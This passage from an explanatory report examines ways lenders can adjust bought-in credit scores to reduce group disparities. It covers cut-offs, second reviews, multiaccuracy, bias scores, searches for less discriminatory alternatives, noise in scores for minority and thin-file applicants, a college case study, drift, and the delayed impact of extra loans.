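Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe disparate treatment as explicitly treating individuals differently on a prohibited basis. Group cut-offs do this openly. With cut-offs of 660 for group a and 620 for group b, two applicants who both score 640 get different answers because of their group. Good intentions don't change that. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, note that the law generally prohibits favouring any class of borrowers, even one that has suffered discrimination in the past. The main exception was for special purpose credit programmes, which a 2026 rule has practically closed to for-profit lenders, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre. The same rule takes disparate impact out of Regulation B but keeps the ban on disparate treatment, as KPMG reports.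 (The section on who answers for the outcome in the United States covers both changes.)

It is less clear whether a lender may use group data to design a rule that then ignores the applicant's group. Many lenders assume that they may not. Black and colleagues disagree, following a 2022 article by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, although they leave the legal analysis out of their own paper. The argument for allowing it is that a bank can compare two scores, pick the one with the smaller racial gap and apply it to everyone without changing any applicant's result because of that applicant's race. Lenders also can't test for disparate impact without group data, and Regulation B lets them collect it for self-tests, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The argument against is that the bank still considered race when it chose the rule. A lender therefore takes less legal risk if it keeps group data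 out of individual decisions, and the least if it uses the data only to measure results.

### One lower cut-off for everyone

The simplest correction of this kind is to move the single cut-off. The bank in the running example has 1,000 applicants in each group and uses a cut-off of 660, which gives true positive rates of 80% and 60% in the two groups. If it lowers the cut-off to 620 for everyone, the rates become 85% and 80%, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.84. Profit falls from $202,000 to $180,000.

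That is only $2,000 less than the bank earned when it lowered the cut-off for group b alone, because few people in group a score between 620 and 660. A gap of 5 points remains, but the rule never refers to group. A cut-off of 580 closes the gap completely, with both rates at 90%, but profit drops to $140,000.

The result depends on how the scores are distributed. If many future defaulters from group a also scored just below 660, a shared cut-off would cost much more than separate ones. The bank also has little or no repayment data on applicants who scored below 660, so it would be wise to lower the cut-off in small steps and watch how the new loans perform.

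### More data, and a second look at refused applicants

A lower cut-off lets in good payers and defaulters alike. Additional data can help to separate them. Regulation B generally lets a lender consider any information it obtains, according to the FDIC, a US bank regulator, subject to the law's other limits. For its own customers, the bank can see cash flow, meaning the money that moves in and out of an account. It can add such a measure $x$ to its own scorecard alongside the score:

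$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 x$$

The bank estimates the weights from data on its past borrowers, without knowing anyone's group. A healthy account can then offset an applicant's weak score.

The way a lender defines its own data can also put some groups at a disadvantage. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can disadvantage older applicants because it ignores differences in tax rates. A fairer measure would count untaxed income as worth more than the same amount of taxed income. A lender can make that change without changing the bought-in score.

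The bank can also reserve the extra data for a second review of people it would otherwise refuse. In the running example, 60 people in group a score from 620 up to 660, and 40 of them would repay. In group b, 200 people score in that range, and 120 would repay. Suppose the bank checks the accounts of all 260 people and approves those with a regular monthly surplus. If three quarters of those who would repay have a surplus, and a quarter of those who would default, the bank makes 120 more good loans and 25 more bad ones, and its profit rises by $18,500. The gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to 9.

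In general, if $t_g$ is the share of a group's good payers who clear the cut-off and $q_g$ is the share of the remaining good payers whom the review rescues, then

$$TPR_g = t_g + (1-t_g)\,q_g$$

If the review approves the same share $q$ of refused good payers in both groups, the gap shrinks by that share. Here the gap shrinks more, because the review approves 38% of them in group b and 19% in group a. The rate is higher in group b because more of its refused good payers are close to the cut-off.

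But the extra data could favour group a. If only a fifth of the good payers under review in group b had a monthly surplus, the gap would stay at almost 20 points. A new variable can also be a proxy, predicting repayment mainly because it indicates group. The bank can check this with the Federal Reserve's test, refitting the scorecard on people from a single group to see whether the variable keeps its weight. The review must cover everyone in the score band, because reviewing only group b would be disparate treatment. Loan officers who see names and addresses could also infer an applicant's group and let it influence their decisions.

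### Cut-offs by neighbourhood income

Meursault and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested a lower cut-off for people in poorer neighbourhoods. They used anonymous Equifax credit records from 2000 to 2021 and built two scores, one with logistic regression and one with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A neighbourhood counted as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it was outside a metropolitan area. These categories come from the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve these neighbourhoods.

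Meursault and colleagues simulated a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan. Using the most profitable single cut-off on the XGBoost score, the lender approved 91% of good payers in richer neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. They then kept the cut-off for richer neighbourhoods and lowered the one for poorer neighbourhoods until the rates matched. They chose the cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. Closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%.

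These results are odd. In poorer neighbourhoods, the change raised the share of people who got a loan and repaid it from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got a loan and defaulted from 2.3% to 4.1%. This added more than five good loans for each bad one, which should have increased profit if a default cancels the profit from only four good loans. The cost of the change may well be small, but the 0.6% figure is not reliable enough to use for planning.

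XGBoost with equal rates was more profitable than logistic regression with a single cut-off. This result is more useful to a lender that buys its score, because the lender could switch to a more accurate score and use part of the extra profit to fund a lower cut-off for poorer areas. The method works with any score, even if the lender knows nothing about the model.

The credit records did not include race, so the study could not measure whether neighbourhood cut-offs narrow racial gaps. They would do so only where neighbourhood income and race are correlated. In the audit example, the bank approved 80% of applicants in the north and 50% in the south, regardless of group. If a lower cut-off raises approvals in the south to 60%, the gap between the groups falls from 24 points to 16, because nine in ten applicants there belong to group b. If the groups were spread evenly across both neighbourhoods,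 the lower cut-off would raise both groups' approval rates equally.

The same correlation makes the method legally risky. Meursault and colleagues say that variables identifying a person's area typically count as proxies, and they leave open whether their cut-offs would be lawful. They argue that the design at least reduces the risk of a claim from applicants in richer neighbourhoods, since none of them faces a higher cut-off than before.

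### Correcting errors without group labels

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, look for kinds of people about whom a model is systematically wrong, without being told anyone's group. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of repayment for someone with application data $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The predictions are multiaccurate if

$$E\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y)\big] \le \alpha$$

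for every test $c$ in a chosen collection, where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. A test might pick out self-employed applicants with short credit histories, for example. The condition then limits how far the average prediction for those people can stray from their actual repayment rate.

The lender first converts the bought-in score into a probability. A simple model, the auditor, then learns to predict the error $f(x)-y$ from the application data. It searches among all applicants, and separately among those the original model rated above and below 50%. If the auditor finds a pattern $h$ that is larger than the tolerance, the lender updates its predictions for the people concerned,

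$$f_{\text{new}}(x) \propto e^{-\eta h(x)} f(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Predictions that were too high fall and those that were too low rise. The lender repeats this, ideally on fresh data each time, until the auditor finds nothing more. If self-employed applicants had a predicted repayment rate of 65% and an actual rate of 80%, their predictions would move up towards 80%.

In a test on recognising sex from photographs, the method cut the error rate for darker-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5%, using 855 labelled images and no information on race or skin colour. On another set of photographs, the error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% for women but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. The method's formal guarantee allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as doing no harm.

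None of the tests used loans. The closest one predicted who earns over $50,000 a year. An auditor with data on 3,017 people, but not their race or sex, reduced the error rate from 19.3% to 14.7%. White people benefited most, with their error rate falling from 20.3% to 15.0%. The rate for Black people, for whom the model was already more accurate, fell from 10.5% to 9.4%.

The method makes predictions more accurate but doesn't necessarily make approvals more equal. In the Federal Reserve's data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores predicted. An auditor that detected this through features related to race would lower Black applicants' predicted repayment rates, so the correction could widen the gap in approvals. The auditor also can't find errors in predictions for kinds of applicants who never got a loan.

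### Estimating the group instead of asking

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, replace the applicant's group with an estimate. Their method needs group labels for past applicants, to train a model that predicts group from the other features. It then gives each new applicant a bias score. For equal approval rates, with $a$ as the favoured group and $\hat D$ as the original decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the score is

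$$s(x) = \frac{(2\hat D-1)\left[\dfrac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)} - \dfrac{P(b\mid x)}{P(b)}\right]}{|2p(x)-1|}$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of repayment. The top measures how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap, and the bottom measures how confident the original decision was. The lender reverses every decision with a bias score above a threshold, which it chooses on past data.

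Suppose the groups are the same size and the original rule approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. An approved applicant with a 60% chance of repaying who is 90% likely to belong to group a has a bias score of 1.6/0.2 = 8. With a 95% chance of repaying, the score would be only 1.8. A refused applicant with a 40% chance of repaying who is 90% likely to belong to group b also scores 8. With a threshold of 5, the first loses the loan, the second keeps it and the third gains one. This is much like reject option classification with a guessed group. Chen and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are right, no other rule based on the same features meets the chosen limit on the gap with higher accuracy. (Lenders care about profit, so a bank would put the expected cost of reversing the decision on the bottom instead.)

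In one test on photographs of celebrities, the method reduced the larger of the two gaps in error rates between men and women from 44.9 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.5%. It did worse on 5,278 records about criminal reoffending, which were too few to estimate either probability reliably, and it missed its targets for the gaps on new data. None of the tests involved lending.

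Chen and colleagues' method doesn't need data on the applicant's group at the time of decision, but it uses an estimate of that group to help determine who gets a loan. Chen and colleagues show that when the features reveal the group with certainty, the rule becomes a separate cut-off for each group. A lender that refused someone because their surname and address suggested that they were white would have a hard time arguing that race played no part.

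| Correction | Group data needed for design | Group data used at decision | Could it count as a proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lower cut-off | Only to measure the effect | None | No new variable |
| Own data or second review | Only to measure the effect | None | Depends on the data added |
| Cut-offs by neighbourhood income | None beyond neighbourhood income | None, but uses the address | Likely |
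| Multiaccuracy | None | None | Depends on the features |
| Bias score | Labels for past applicants | An estimate of the group | Almost certainly |

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Disparate impact law gives lenders a reason to compare these options. Gillis and colleagues describe three steps in a claim. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice creates a disparity. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need with a smaller disparity. Courts have rarely reached the third step in lending cases, so there is little guidance on how to search for an alternative.

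Gillis and colleagues propose a precise test. An alternative must approve at least as large a share of good payers as the current model and no larger a share of defaulters:

$$TPR_{\text{new}} \ge TPR_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad FPR_{\text{new}} \le FPR_{\text{old}}$$

The rates in this test cover all applicants together. Among the linear models that pass, the software finds the one with the smallest disparity, or proves that none improves on the current model. This requires training new models, but a lender that can't retrain its score can still apply the test to its choice of vendor, score version, cut-off and method of combining the score with other data.

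To compare candidate scores, the bank applies each one to the same past applicants and works out the decisions at each possible cut-off. The table adds an invented alternative score that identifies 60 more good payers in group b and is otherwise as good as the current one.

| Candidate | Good loans, bad loans | Gap in true positive rates | Profit | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score at 660 | 1,000, 140 | 20 points | $202,000 | Baseline |
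| Current score at 620 | 1,160, 240 | 5 points | $180,000 | No |
| Current score with second review | 1,120, 165 | 9 points | $220,500 | No |
| Rival score | 1,060, 140 | 10 points | $220,000, less any extra fee | Yes |

Moving the cut-off on the same score can almost never pass the test, because a lower cut-off approves more people who default and a higher one rejects more people who would repay. The second review also fails, even though it earns the most. The test is therefore too strict for a lender concerned mainly with profit, and Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that more complex lending tasks may need different conditions. A bank could instead require that profit fall by no more than, say, 1%, and choose the candidate with the smallest gap.

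Comparing the current score with a rival on repayment data favours the current score, because the data leave out good payers who would have qualified only under the rival. If the bank tries hundreds of combinations, the one with the smallest gap will come first partly by chance, so the bank should check it on applicants it didn't use in the search.

Coston and colleagues offer a way to test whether a bought-in score's disparity is avoidable, using only the score's average prediction error and no knowledge of its workings. The analyst builds models from whatever data is available, keeps those whose average error is about as low as the score's, and finds the smallest and largest disparities among them. When they applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, its disparity between Black and white defendants was larger than that of any comparably accurate model they considered.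 A lender could do the same with the credit reports it buys. If its own models had much smaller disparities at the same accuracy, it would have a strong argument to put to the vendor, or a reason to stop buying the score.

### What lenders do in practice

Interviews by Black and colleagues show that ordinary practice is far from all this. They approached more than 100 people and spoke to 35, from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. They asked engineers about techniques and metrics, for example, and lawyers about how the law shaped testing. Two researchers reviewed each transcript. The sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too kindly. The interviews predate the 2026 rule change.

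Most interviewees who discussed reducing disparities relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis. The analyst removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap narrows without much loss of accuracy. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models. One likely reason is that when many inputs carry similar information, the others make up for the one removed. The method is cruder for a bought-in score, because the lender can't remove the score's individual inputs and can only drop the whole score from its own scorecard.

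Many firms also keep a firewall between the people who build models and the people who test them for discrimination. Only the testers see group data, and at some firms the builders don't even see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without knowing how. At another firm, modellers could use an automatic bias estimator only a limited number of times, because a lawyer there feared that 150 runs would be a "backhanded way" of getting at the demographic data. A few firms had started to let the same team do both jobs in sequence.

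The firewall exists because firms fear disparate treatment claims, and the same fear keeps many from using newer methods that use group data during training. Some firms went further and trained thousands of candidate models without group data, then used that data only to pick the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the best. This is close to the comparison of vendors and cut-offs described above, so a lender that buys its score could adopt that comparison and stay within the limits these firms' lawyers set.

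The lender might not act on the results. The business side usually made the final decision, and some firms accepted no loss of performance in exchange for a smaller disparity. Two interviewees found this inconsistent, and one pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

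## What changing the output cannot repair

A correction that uses only the score and the applicant's group can't tell apart two people in the same group with the same score. If one would repay and the other would default, both have the same chance of a loan, whatever cut-offs or lotteries the lender chooses. A score that predicts poorly for a group therefore limits every such correction.

### The information limit

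Hardt and colleagues call a decision rule "derived" if it depends only on the score, the group and chance. Let $q_g(s)$ be the probability that such a rule approves someone in group $g$ with score $s$. The group's error rates are then

$$TPR_g = \sum_s q_g(s)\,P(S=s \mid Y=1, A=g) \qquad FPR_g = \sum_s q_g(s)\,P(S=s \mid Y=0, A=g)$$

The bank chooses $q_g$, and the score determines everything else. In particular, it determines how the share of the group's good payers who have a given score compares with the share of its defaulters who have that score:

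$$L_g(s) = \frac{P(S=s \mid Y=1, A=g)}{P(S=s \mid Y=0, A=g)}$$

To approve as many good payers as possible for a given false positive rate, the bank should start with the scores where the ratio of good payers to defaulters is highest and work down. If that ratio always rises with the score, the bank needs only a single cut-off for the group, with random approval at the cut-off score if necessary. Varying the cut-off traces the group's ROC curve. If the ratio dips somewhere, the bank can bridge the dip by choosing at random between two cut-offs. No derived rule can do better than the resulting envelope.

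In the running example, at a false positive rate of 30%, the highest possible true positive rate is 80% for group a and 70% for group b. The bank can lower group a's rate to 70%, as it did to satisfy separation, but it can't raise group b's.

More information could help the bank distinguish people who will repay from those who won't. Of the 200 people in group b who score from 620 up to 660, 120 would repay. If the bank knows only that they are in this range and lends to 100 of them, it can expect 60 good loans and 40 bad ones, a loss of $10,000. Suppose a better score split the same people into 100 with a 90% chance of repaying and 100 with a 30% chance. Lending to the first 100 would produce 90 good loans and 10 bad ones, a gain of $20,000. The bank can sometimes make this kind of distinction using its own data on its customers, which is why the second review in the previous section worked.

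### When correcting afterwards is much worse than retraining

Correcting a finished model can sacrifice a great deal of accuracy. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct a case where there is an accurate rule that satisfies separation, but a bank correcting the model's decisions can do no better than chance.

In one version of the example, the two groups are equally large, and 95% of the first group and 5% of the second would repay. Besides group membership, the model has one feature, which correctly predicts whether a person will repay for 90% of the people in each group. When the feature and group membership disagree, group membership is the more reliable predictor. The most accurate yes-or-no model therefore ignores the feature and is right 95% of the time by approving everyone in the first group and refusing everyone in the second.

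Everyone in a group has the same decision, so a bank that wants to correct these decisions cannot use them to distinguish between people within a group. It can satisfy separation only by approving the same share of each group at random, which is wrong half the time. A model trained with separation as a condition would have used the feature and been wrong only 10% of the time. More generally, if predicting from the group is wrong for a share $\epsilon$ of people and predicting from the feature is wrong for about $2\epsilon$, training with the condition gives an error rate of at most $2\epsilon$, while correcting afterwards gives at least 50% for any $\epsilon$ below 25%.

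This example depends on the model returning only yes or no. If it returned accurate repayment probabilities, they would be 99% or 68% in the first group and 32% or 1% in the second, depending on the feature. A bank could then use cut-offs of, say, 80% for the first group and 20% for the second to approve exactly the people with the favourable feature. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' guarantee that correcting the best possible score loses nothing.

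But a score from a simplified model can fail in the same way as the yes-or-no decisions. Woodworth and colleagues show that if the model may use only a few features, the best-fitting version can keep group membership and drop the useful feature, so the bank again ends up with a lottery.

A milder version of the problem is plausible in real credit markets, although commercial scores exclude race and groups don't differ as much as 95% and 5%. The Federal Reserve kept only the measures that best predicted payment among everyone with a given type of file. A procedure like this may drop a measure that is informative mainly about a small group, and the lender can't put it back.

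Retraining isn't easy for the scorer either. Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding the best yes-or-no model under separation is computationally intractable in general, and they propose a weaker condition that is practical to train with. Their procedure first trains a model to satisfy separation approximately, but it still post-processes the model's decisions afterward, using fresh data.

### How much less informative credit scores are for some groups

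How much these limits matter in practice depends on how much the accuracy of real scores differs between groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this for VantageScore 3.0 among people who applied for US mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million people to property records, lender data and a marketing database. They estimated race and ethnicity with a form of BISG and combined all minorities into one group.

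Refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, so the study used their other debts. About 91% of them had at least one credit account. The study counted someone as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within 24 months of applying. This measure is a loose substitute for mortgage default: among people who did get a mortgage, it identified only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage payments.

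By this measure, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.787 for the lowest-income quarter of applicants and 0.868 for the rest. Recalibrating the score by group would not close these gaps, because AUC depends on the order of applicants within a group and recalibration preserves that order.

To test whether the scoring algorithm was the cause, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. The machine-learning versions used 219 measures from credit records. They then trained a separate model for each group, in case the same behaviour predicted default differently in each, and also tried giving the groups equal weight, in case the majority had dominated the training.

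| AUC on the test sample | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither change narrowed the gap noticeably, so giving the scorer access to race would have helped little. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the problem lies mainly in the data and that better algorithms alone won't solve it.

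In the same table, XGBoost was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else. Part of that advantage is artificial, because the researchers trained XGBoost on the same kind of applicants and the same outcome that they tested it on. Still, a better algorithm can help people in a badly served group even if it helps others just as much. This result and the simulation by Meursault and colleagues both support switching to a more accurate score.

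### Thin files and past defaults

Blattner and Nelson found that the score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts in their files and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also lower for people who had previously fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt (0.72) than for people with no past default (0.82). Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

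The researchers sorted credit files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in how common each type was among each group accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap by income. Thin files are therefore an important cause, but past defaults and a lack of varied accounts also contribute to those percentages.

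The rest of the gap came mostly from people with clean files, whose first default is harder to predict if they belong to a minority or have a low income. Adding payday loan records to the models didn't narrow the gap, though these groups may borrow more from payday lenders, who often don't report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may explain this part of the gap. If so, even a complete record of past borrowing would leave some of it.

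### What the noise costs applicants

To estimate how this affects lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines imperfect signals. Each applicant has a true creditworthiness that the lender can't see. The lender sees the credit score $s_1$ and a summary of everything else it knows, $s_2$, and estimates creditworthiness as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2 + h_0\,\mu_g}{h_1 + h_2 + h_0}$$

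where $\mu_g$ is the average in the applicant's group. Each $h$ is a precision, which is one divided by a variance. The noisier the score, the smaller $h_1$ is and the closer the estimate stays to the group average. Safe applicants then find it harder to stand out.

The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. On these estimates, a lender with only the score would give it 98% of the weight for a non-minority applicant and 87% for a minority applicant, and give the rest to the group average.

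These estimates required the default rate of marginal borrowers, meaning those who only just got a loan. If lenders' information were worthless, marginal borrowers would be no riskier than the average borrower, so the difference between the two groups' default rates indicates how much lenders know. Banks lend more freely shortly before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, and the extra loans show how often marginal borrowers default. In minority lending, 6.9% of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of all borrowers. In non-minority lending, the figures were 6.3% and 4.2%.

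Blattner and Nelson then changed what the lender knew and simulated its decisions again. In the table, "wrongly refused" is the share of refused applicants whom the lender would have approved if it had known their exact risk of default.

| What the lender knows | Minority: approval gap | Minority: wrongly refused | Low-income: approval gap | Low-income: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and other information | 17.1 points | 9.7% | 17.8 points | 6.2% |
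| Score only | 16.2 points | 14.0% | 19.2 points | 12.6% |
| Score made equally precise for both groups | 9.1 points | 6.0% | 17.0 points | 8.6% |

Making scores equally precise nearly halved the approval gap for minority applicants. It hardly changed the gap for low-income applicants, and the share of low-income applicants wrongly refused rose. More precise scores also identify risky applicants whom the lender would otherwise have approved. The low-income results are less reliable because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to this group.

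The simulation holds the groups' true default risks constant, so it isolates the effect of noise. It also assumes the lender knows how noisy scores are in each group and adjusts for it. A US lender can't openly adjust by race, but it can treat a thin credit file as less informative than a thick one for any applicant.

The middle row of the table matters most to a lender that can't improve its score. Without the bank's other information, wrongful refusals roughly doubled among low-income applicants and rose by almost half among minority applicants. This is a good reason to use more than a bought-in score.

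Blattner and Nelson also warn that the problem may perpetuate itself, because people who can't get credit can't build the records that would make their scores more accurate. A lender that approves someone with a thin file and reports the payments helps fix this, but only for future decisions.

### People with no score

Changing the output does nothing for an applicant who has no score, as was the case for about a fifth of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample. Cut-offs, recalibration and quantile matching can only be applied to an existing score. Studies of a score's accuracy can't include these people either, although they are the group lenders know least about.

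Let $v_g$ be the share of a group's good payers who have a score, $t_g$ the true positive rate among them, and $r_g$ the share of the unscored good payers who get a loan some other way. The group's overall rate is

$$TPR_g = v_g\,t_g + (1-v_g)\,r_g$$

Suppose that 90% of good payers in group a have a score, compared with 75% in group b. The bank sets a separate cut-off for each group so that 80% of scored good payers in each get a loan, and it refuses everyone without a score. Its records of scored applicants show equal opportunity, but among all good payers, 72% get a loan in group a and only 60% in group b.

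The bank could hide the gap by lowering group b's cut-off further, until it approved 96% of the group's scored good payers. In the running example, the cut-off would have to fall well below 580, where 160 of the remaining 220 applicants would default. The extra loans would go to people with poor scores, and good payers with no score would still get no loans.

A better approach is to raise $r_g$ by assessing unscored applicants on other evidence, such as cash flow in their bank accounts. If the bank approved 80% of unscored good payers in both groups, the gap would disappear. But a bank that has always refused these applicants has no record of how they repay, so it would have to start by offering small loans or approving a small random sample of them.

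### Six corrections tried on a college's prediction system

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to show what can happen when an institution relies on output corrections. The college buys software that helps predict which students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact those rated as at risk. Staff can't see or change much of how the software works.

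The researchers couldn't run corrections on the live system, so they built a replica. They trained XGBoost on the college's data, calibrated it separately for domestic and international students, and then treated it as a black box. They applied six corrections and tested them on 42,138 held-out records. A seventh method was unusable because it handles only two groups at a time and, even for two, would have needed months of computing.

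Being predicted to succeed corresponds to being approved for a loan. The calibrated model gave this prediction to more international students than domestic ones.

| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond calibration | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16 |
| One tuned cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 12 |
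| Separate models of the score by group | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16 |
| Bias scores | 75.6% | 91.2% | 16 |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 21 |
| Individual bias correction | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20 |
| Group cut-offs aiming at 50% | 47.0% | 43.6% | 3, reversed |

Reject option and individual bias correction widened the gap. Both depend on identifying the disadvantaged group, and the researchers' software treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already had the more favourable predictions. Individual bias correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students. This raised the share of struggling international students rated as safe from 56% to 77%, and advisers would not have contacted the students with that rating.

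McConvey and colleagues checked this explanation by instead naming the group with the less favourable predictions as disadvantaged. Reject option then narrowed the gap, as intended, to just under 9 points, but it also missed more struggling domestic students. Individual bias correction changed no predictions, because other steps in the adapted method also assumed that the group to help was small.

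Group cut-offs aiming at 50% came closest to equal rates, but they sharply reduced true positive rates. McConvey and colleagues report falls of 30 to 37 points. In their detailed results, the falls were 29 to 48 points for the larger groups, with the largest among international students, from 98% to 50%. Much of this fall comes from the target, because the model had predicted success for about 82% of students and lowering that to 50% was bound to reclassify many good students. A bank using the same method would probably choose a target near its current approval rate.

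The bias-score method did little for residency, but it almost eliminated the small gap in true positive rates between men and women by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who would fail or leave, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call results like this "fairness theatre", where the reported measure improves while the mistakes that affect people stay the same or get worse. However, their version of the method guessed each student's gender from the score alone, so it was a weak test of what Chen and colleagues had proposed.

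Some groups of students were too small to correct for. Only 42 people in the test data had an unknown or non-binary gender. The calibrated model correctly predicted success for 67% of those among them who succeeded, with an uncertainty range of 43% to 88%. A bank with a few dozen applicants from a group would face the same uncertainty.

McConvey and colleagues couldn't compare the replica's predictions with those of the live system, and they don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. They do expect other buyers of sealed models to have the same kinds of failure. The mistake about group size could also happen in lending. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, Asian people were the smallest of the four groups and had the highest average score, so software that favoured the smallest group would have lowered the cutoff for them.

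In other ways the college had an easier task than a bank. It knew how every student had turned out, but a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The researchers had trained the replica on the college's own students, while a credit score comes from other lenders' loans. The college could also legally use age and gender in its predictions. If it wrongly rated a student as at risk, it wasted an adviser's time and perhaps embarrassed the student, whereas a bank's equivalent mistake denies someone a loan.

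### Why corrections stop working

A correction that works when the bank introduces it can fail later. Hardt and colleagues build their correction from the joint distribution of score, group and repayment, so a change in that distribution can undo it.

An earlier example showed how raising both cut-offs can undo a correction. *findr* notes that cut-offs may also vary across products and portfolios, and those that equalise rates for car loans may not do so for credit cards. Suppose the true positive rates match at cut-offs $c_a$ and $c_b$, and the bank raises both by a small number of points $\delta$. The new gap is approximately

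$$TPR_a - TPR_b \approx \delta\,\big[k_b(c_b) - k_a(c_a)\big]$$

where $k_g(c)$ is the share of the group's good payers at each score point near the cut-off. In the running example, each point near the cut-off holds about 0.5% of group b's good payers and 0.33% of group a's. Raising the cut-offs from 660 and 620 to 680 and 640 therefore opens a gap of about 3 points. The bank becomes slightly stricter with everyone, but good payers in group b lose more because more of them score just above their cut-off.

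A new version of the score can have the same effect without any decision by the bank. Suppose the scorer releases a version that adds 20 points to every score in group b and none to group a, and the bank keeps its cut-offs at 660 and 620. If the rates change evenly between the rows of the earlier table, group b's true positive rate rises from 80% to 85% and its false positive rate from 40% to 50%. The bank makes 30 more good loans and 40 more bad ones, which costs it $19,000. Good payers in group a now have the lower approval rate.

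The bank would notice the rise in approvals quickly, but could not measure the error rates until the new loans matured. It is safer to score the same past applicants with both versions of the model and recompute the cut-offs before switching. The bank cannot run this test in advance of a recession or a new advertising campaign, because these change the applicants themselves. Instead, it has to watch for shifts in each group's scores and repayment, and refit the correction when they appear.

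### When extra loans do harm later

Some of the people who get a loan through a correction will default, and a default damages their credit record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this effect. A borrower's score rises by $c_+$ points after repaying and falls by $c_-$ points after defaulting. If someone with score $s$ repays with probability $\rho(s)$, a loan changes their score by an average of

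$$\Delta(s) = c_+\,\rho(s) - c_-\,\big(1-\rho(s)\big)$$

The average change across a group is then

$$\Delta\mu_g = \sum_s P(S=s \mid A=g)\; q_g(s)\; \Delta(s)$$

where $q_g(s)$ is again the chance of approval. People who are refused keep their old score.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points and a default takes off 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. For group b in the running example, the results are:

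| Cut-off for group b | Approval rate | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 740 | 14% | +4 |
| 720 | 21% | +6 |
| 660 | 44% | +10 |
| 620 | 64% | +8 |
| 580 | 78% | +3 |
| None | 100% | −10 |

Lowering the cut-off from 660 to 620 satisfies equal opportunity, but the group's average score rises by 8 points instead of 10. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group does worse than it would if the bank only maximized profit. Approving everyone lowers the group's average score, which they call active harm.

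The result depends on how many points a borrower loses by defaulting. If a default took off only 50 points, lowering the cut-off to 620 would increase the average gain from 14 points to 16. A bank would need to know how its loans actually affect borrowers' scores to tell which case applies.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline. In their model, a bank that maximises profit can't cause a decline if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. That assumption is reasonable because a lender needs many good loans to make up for losing the amount it lent on one default.

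Harm is most likely when the protected group is small. To equalise rates, a bank can lend more to the small group or less to the large one. Lending more to the small group costs less in total, even if many of the loans go bad, so the bank may keep lending well past the point where it helps. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the protected group. If that group contains some very safe people and many very risky ones, its good payers may already be more likely to get a loan than those in the other group, and the bank might equalise the rates by lowering theirs.

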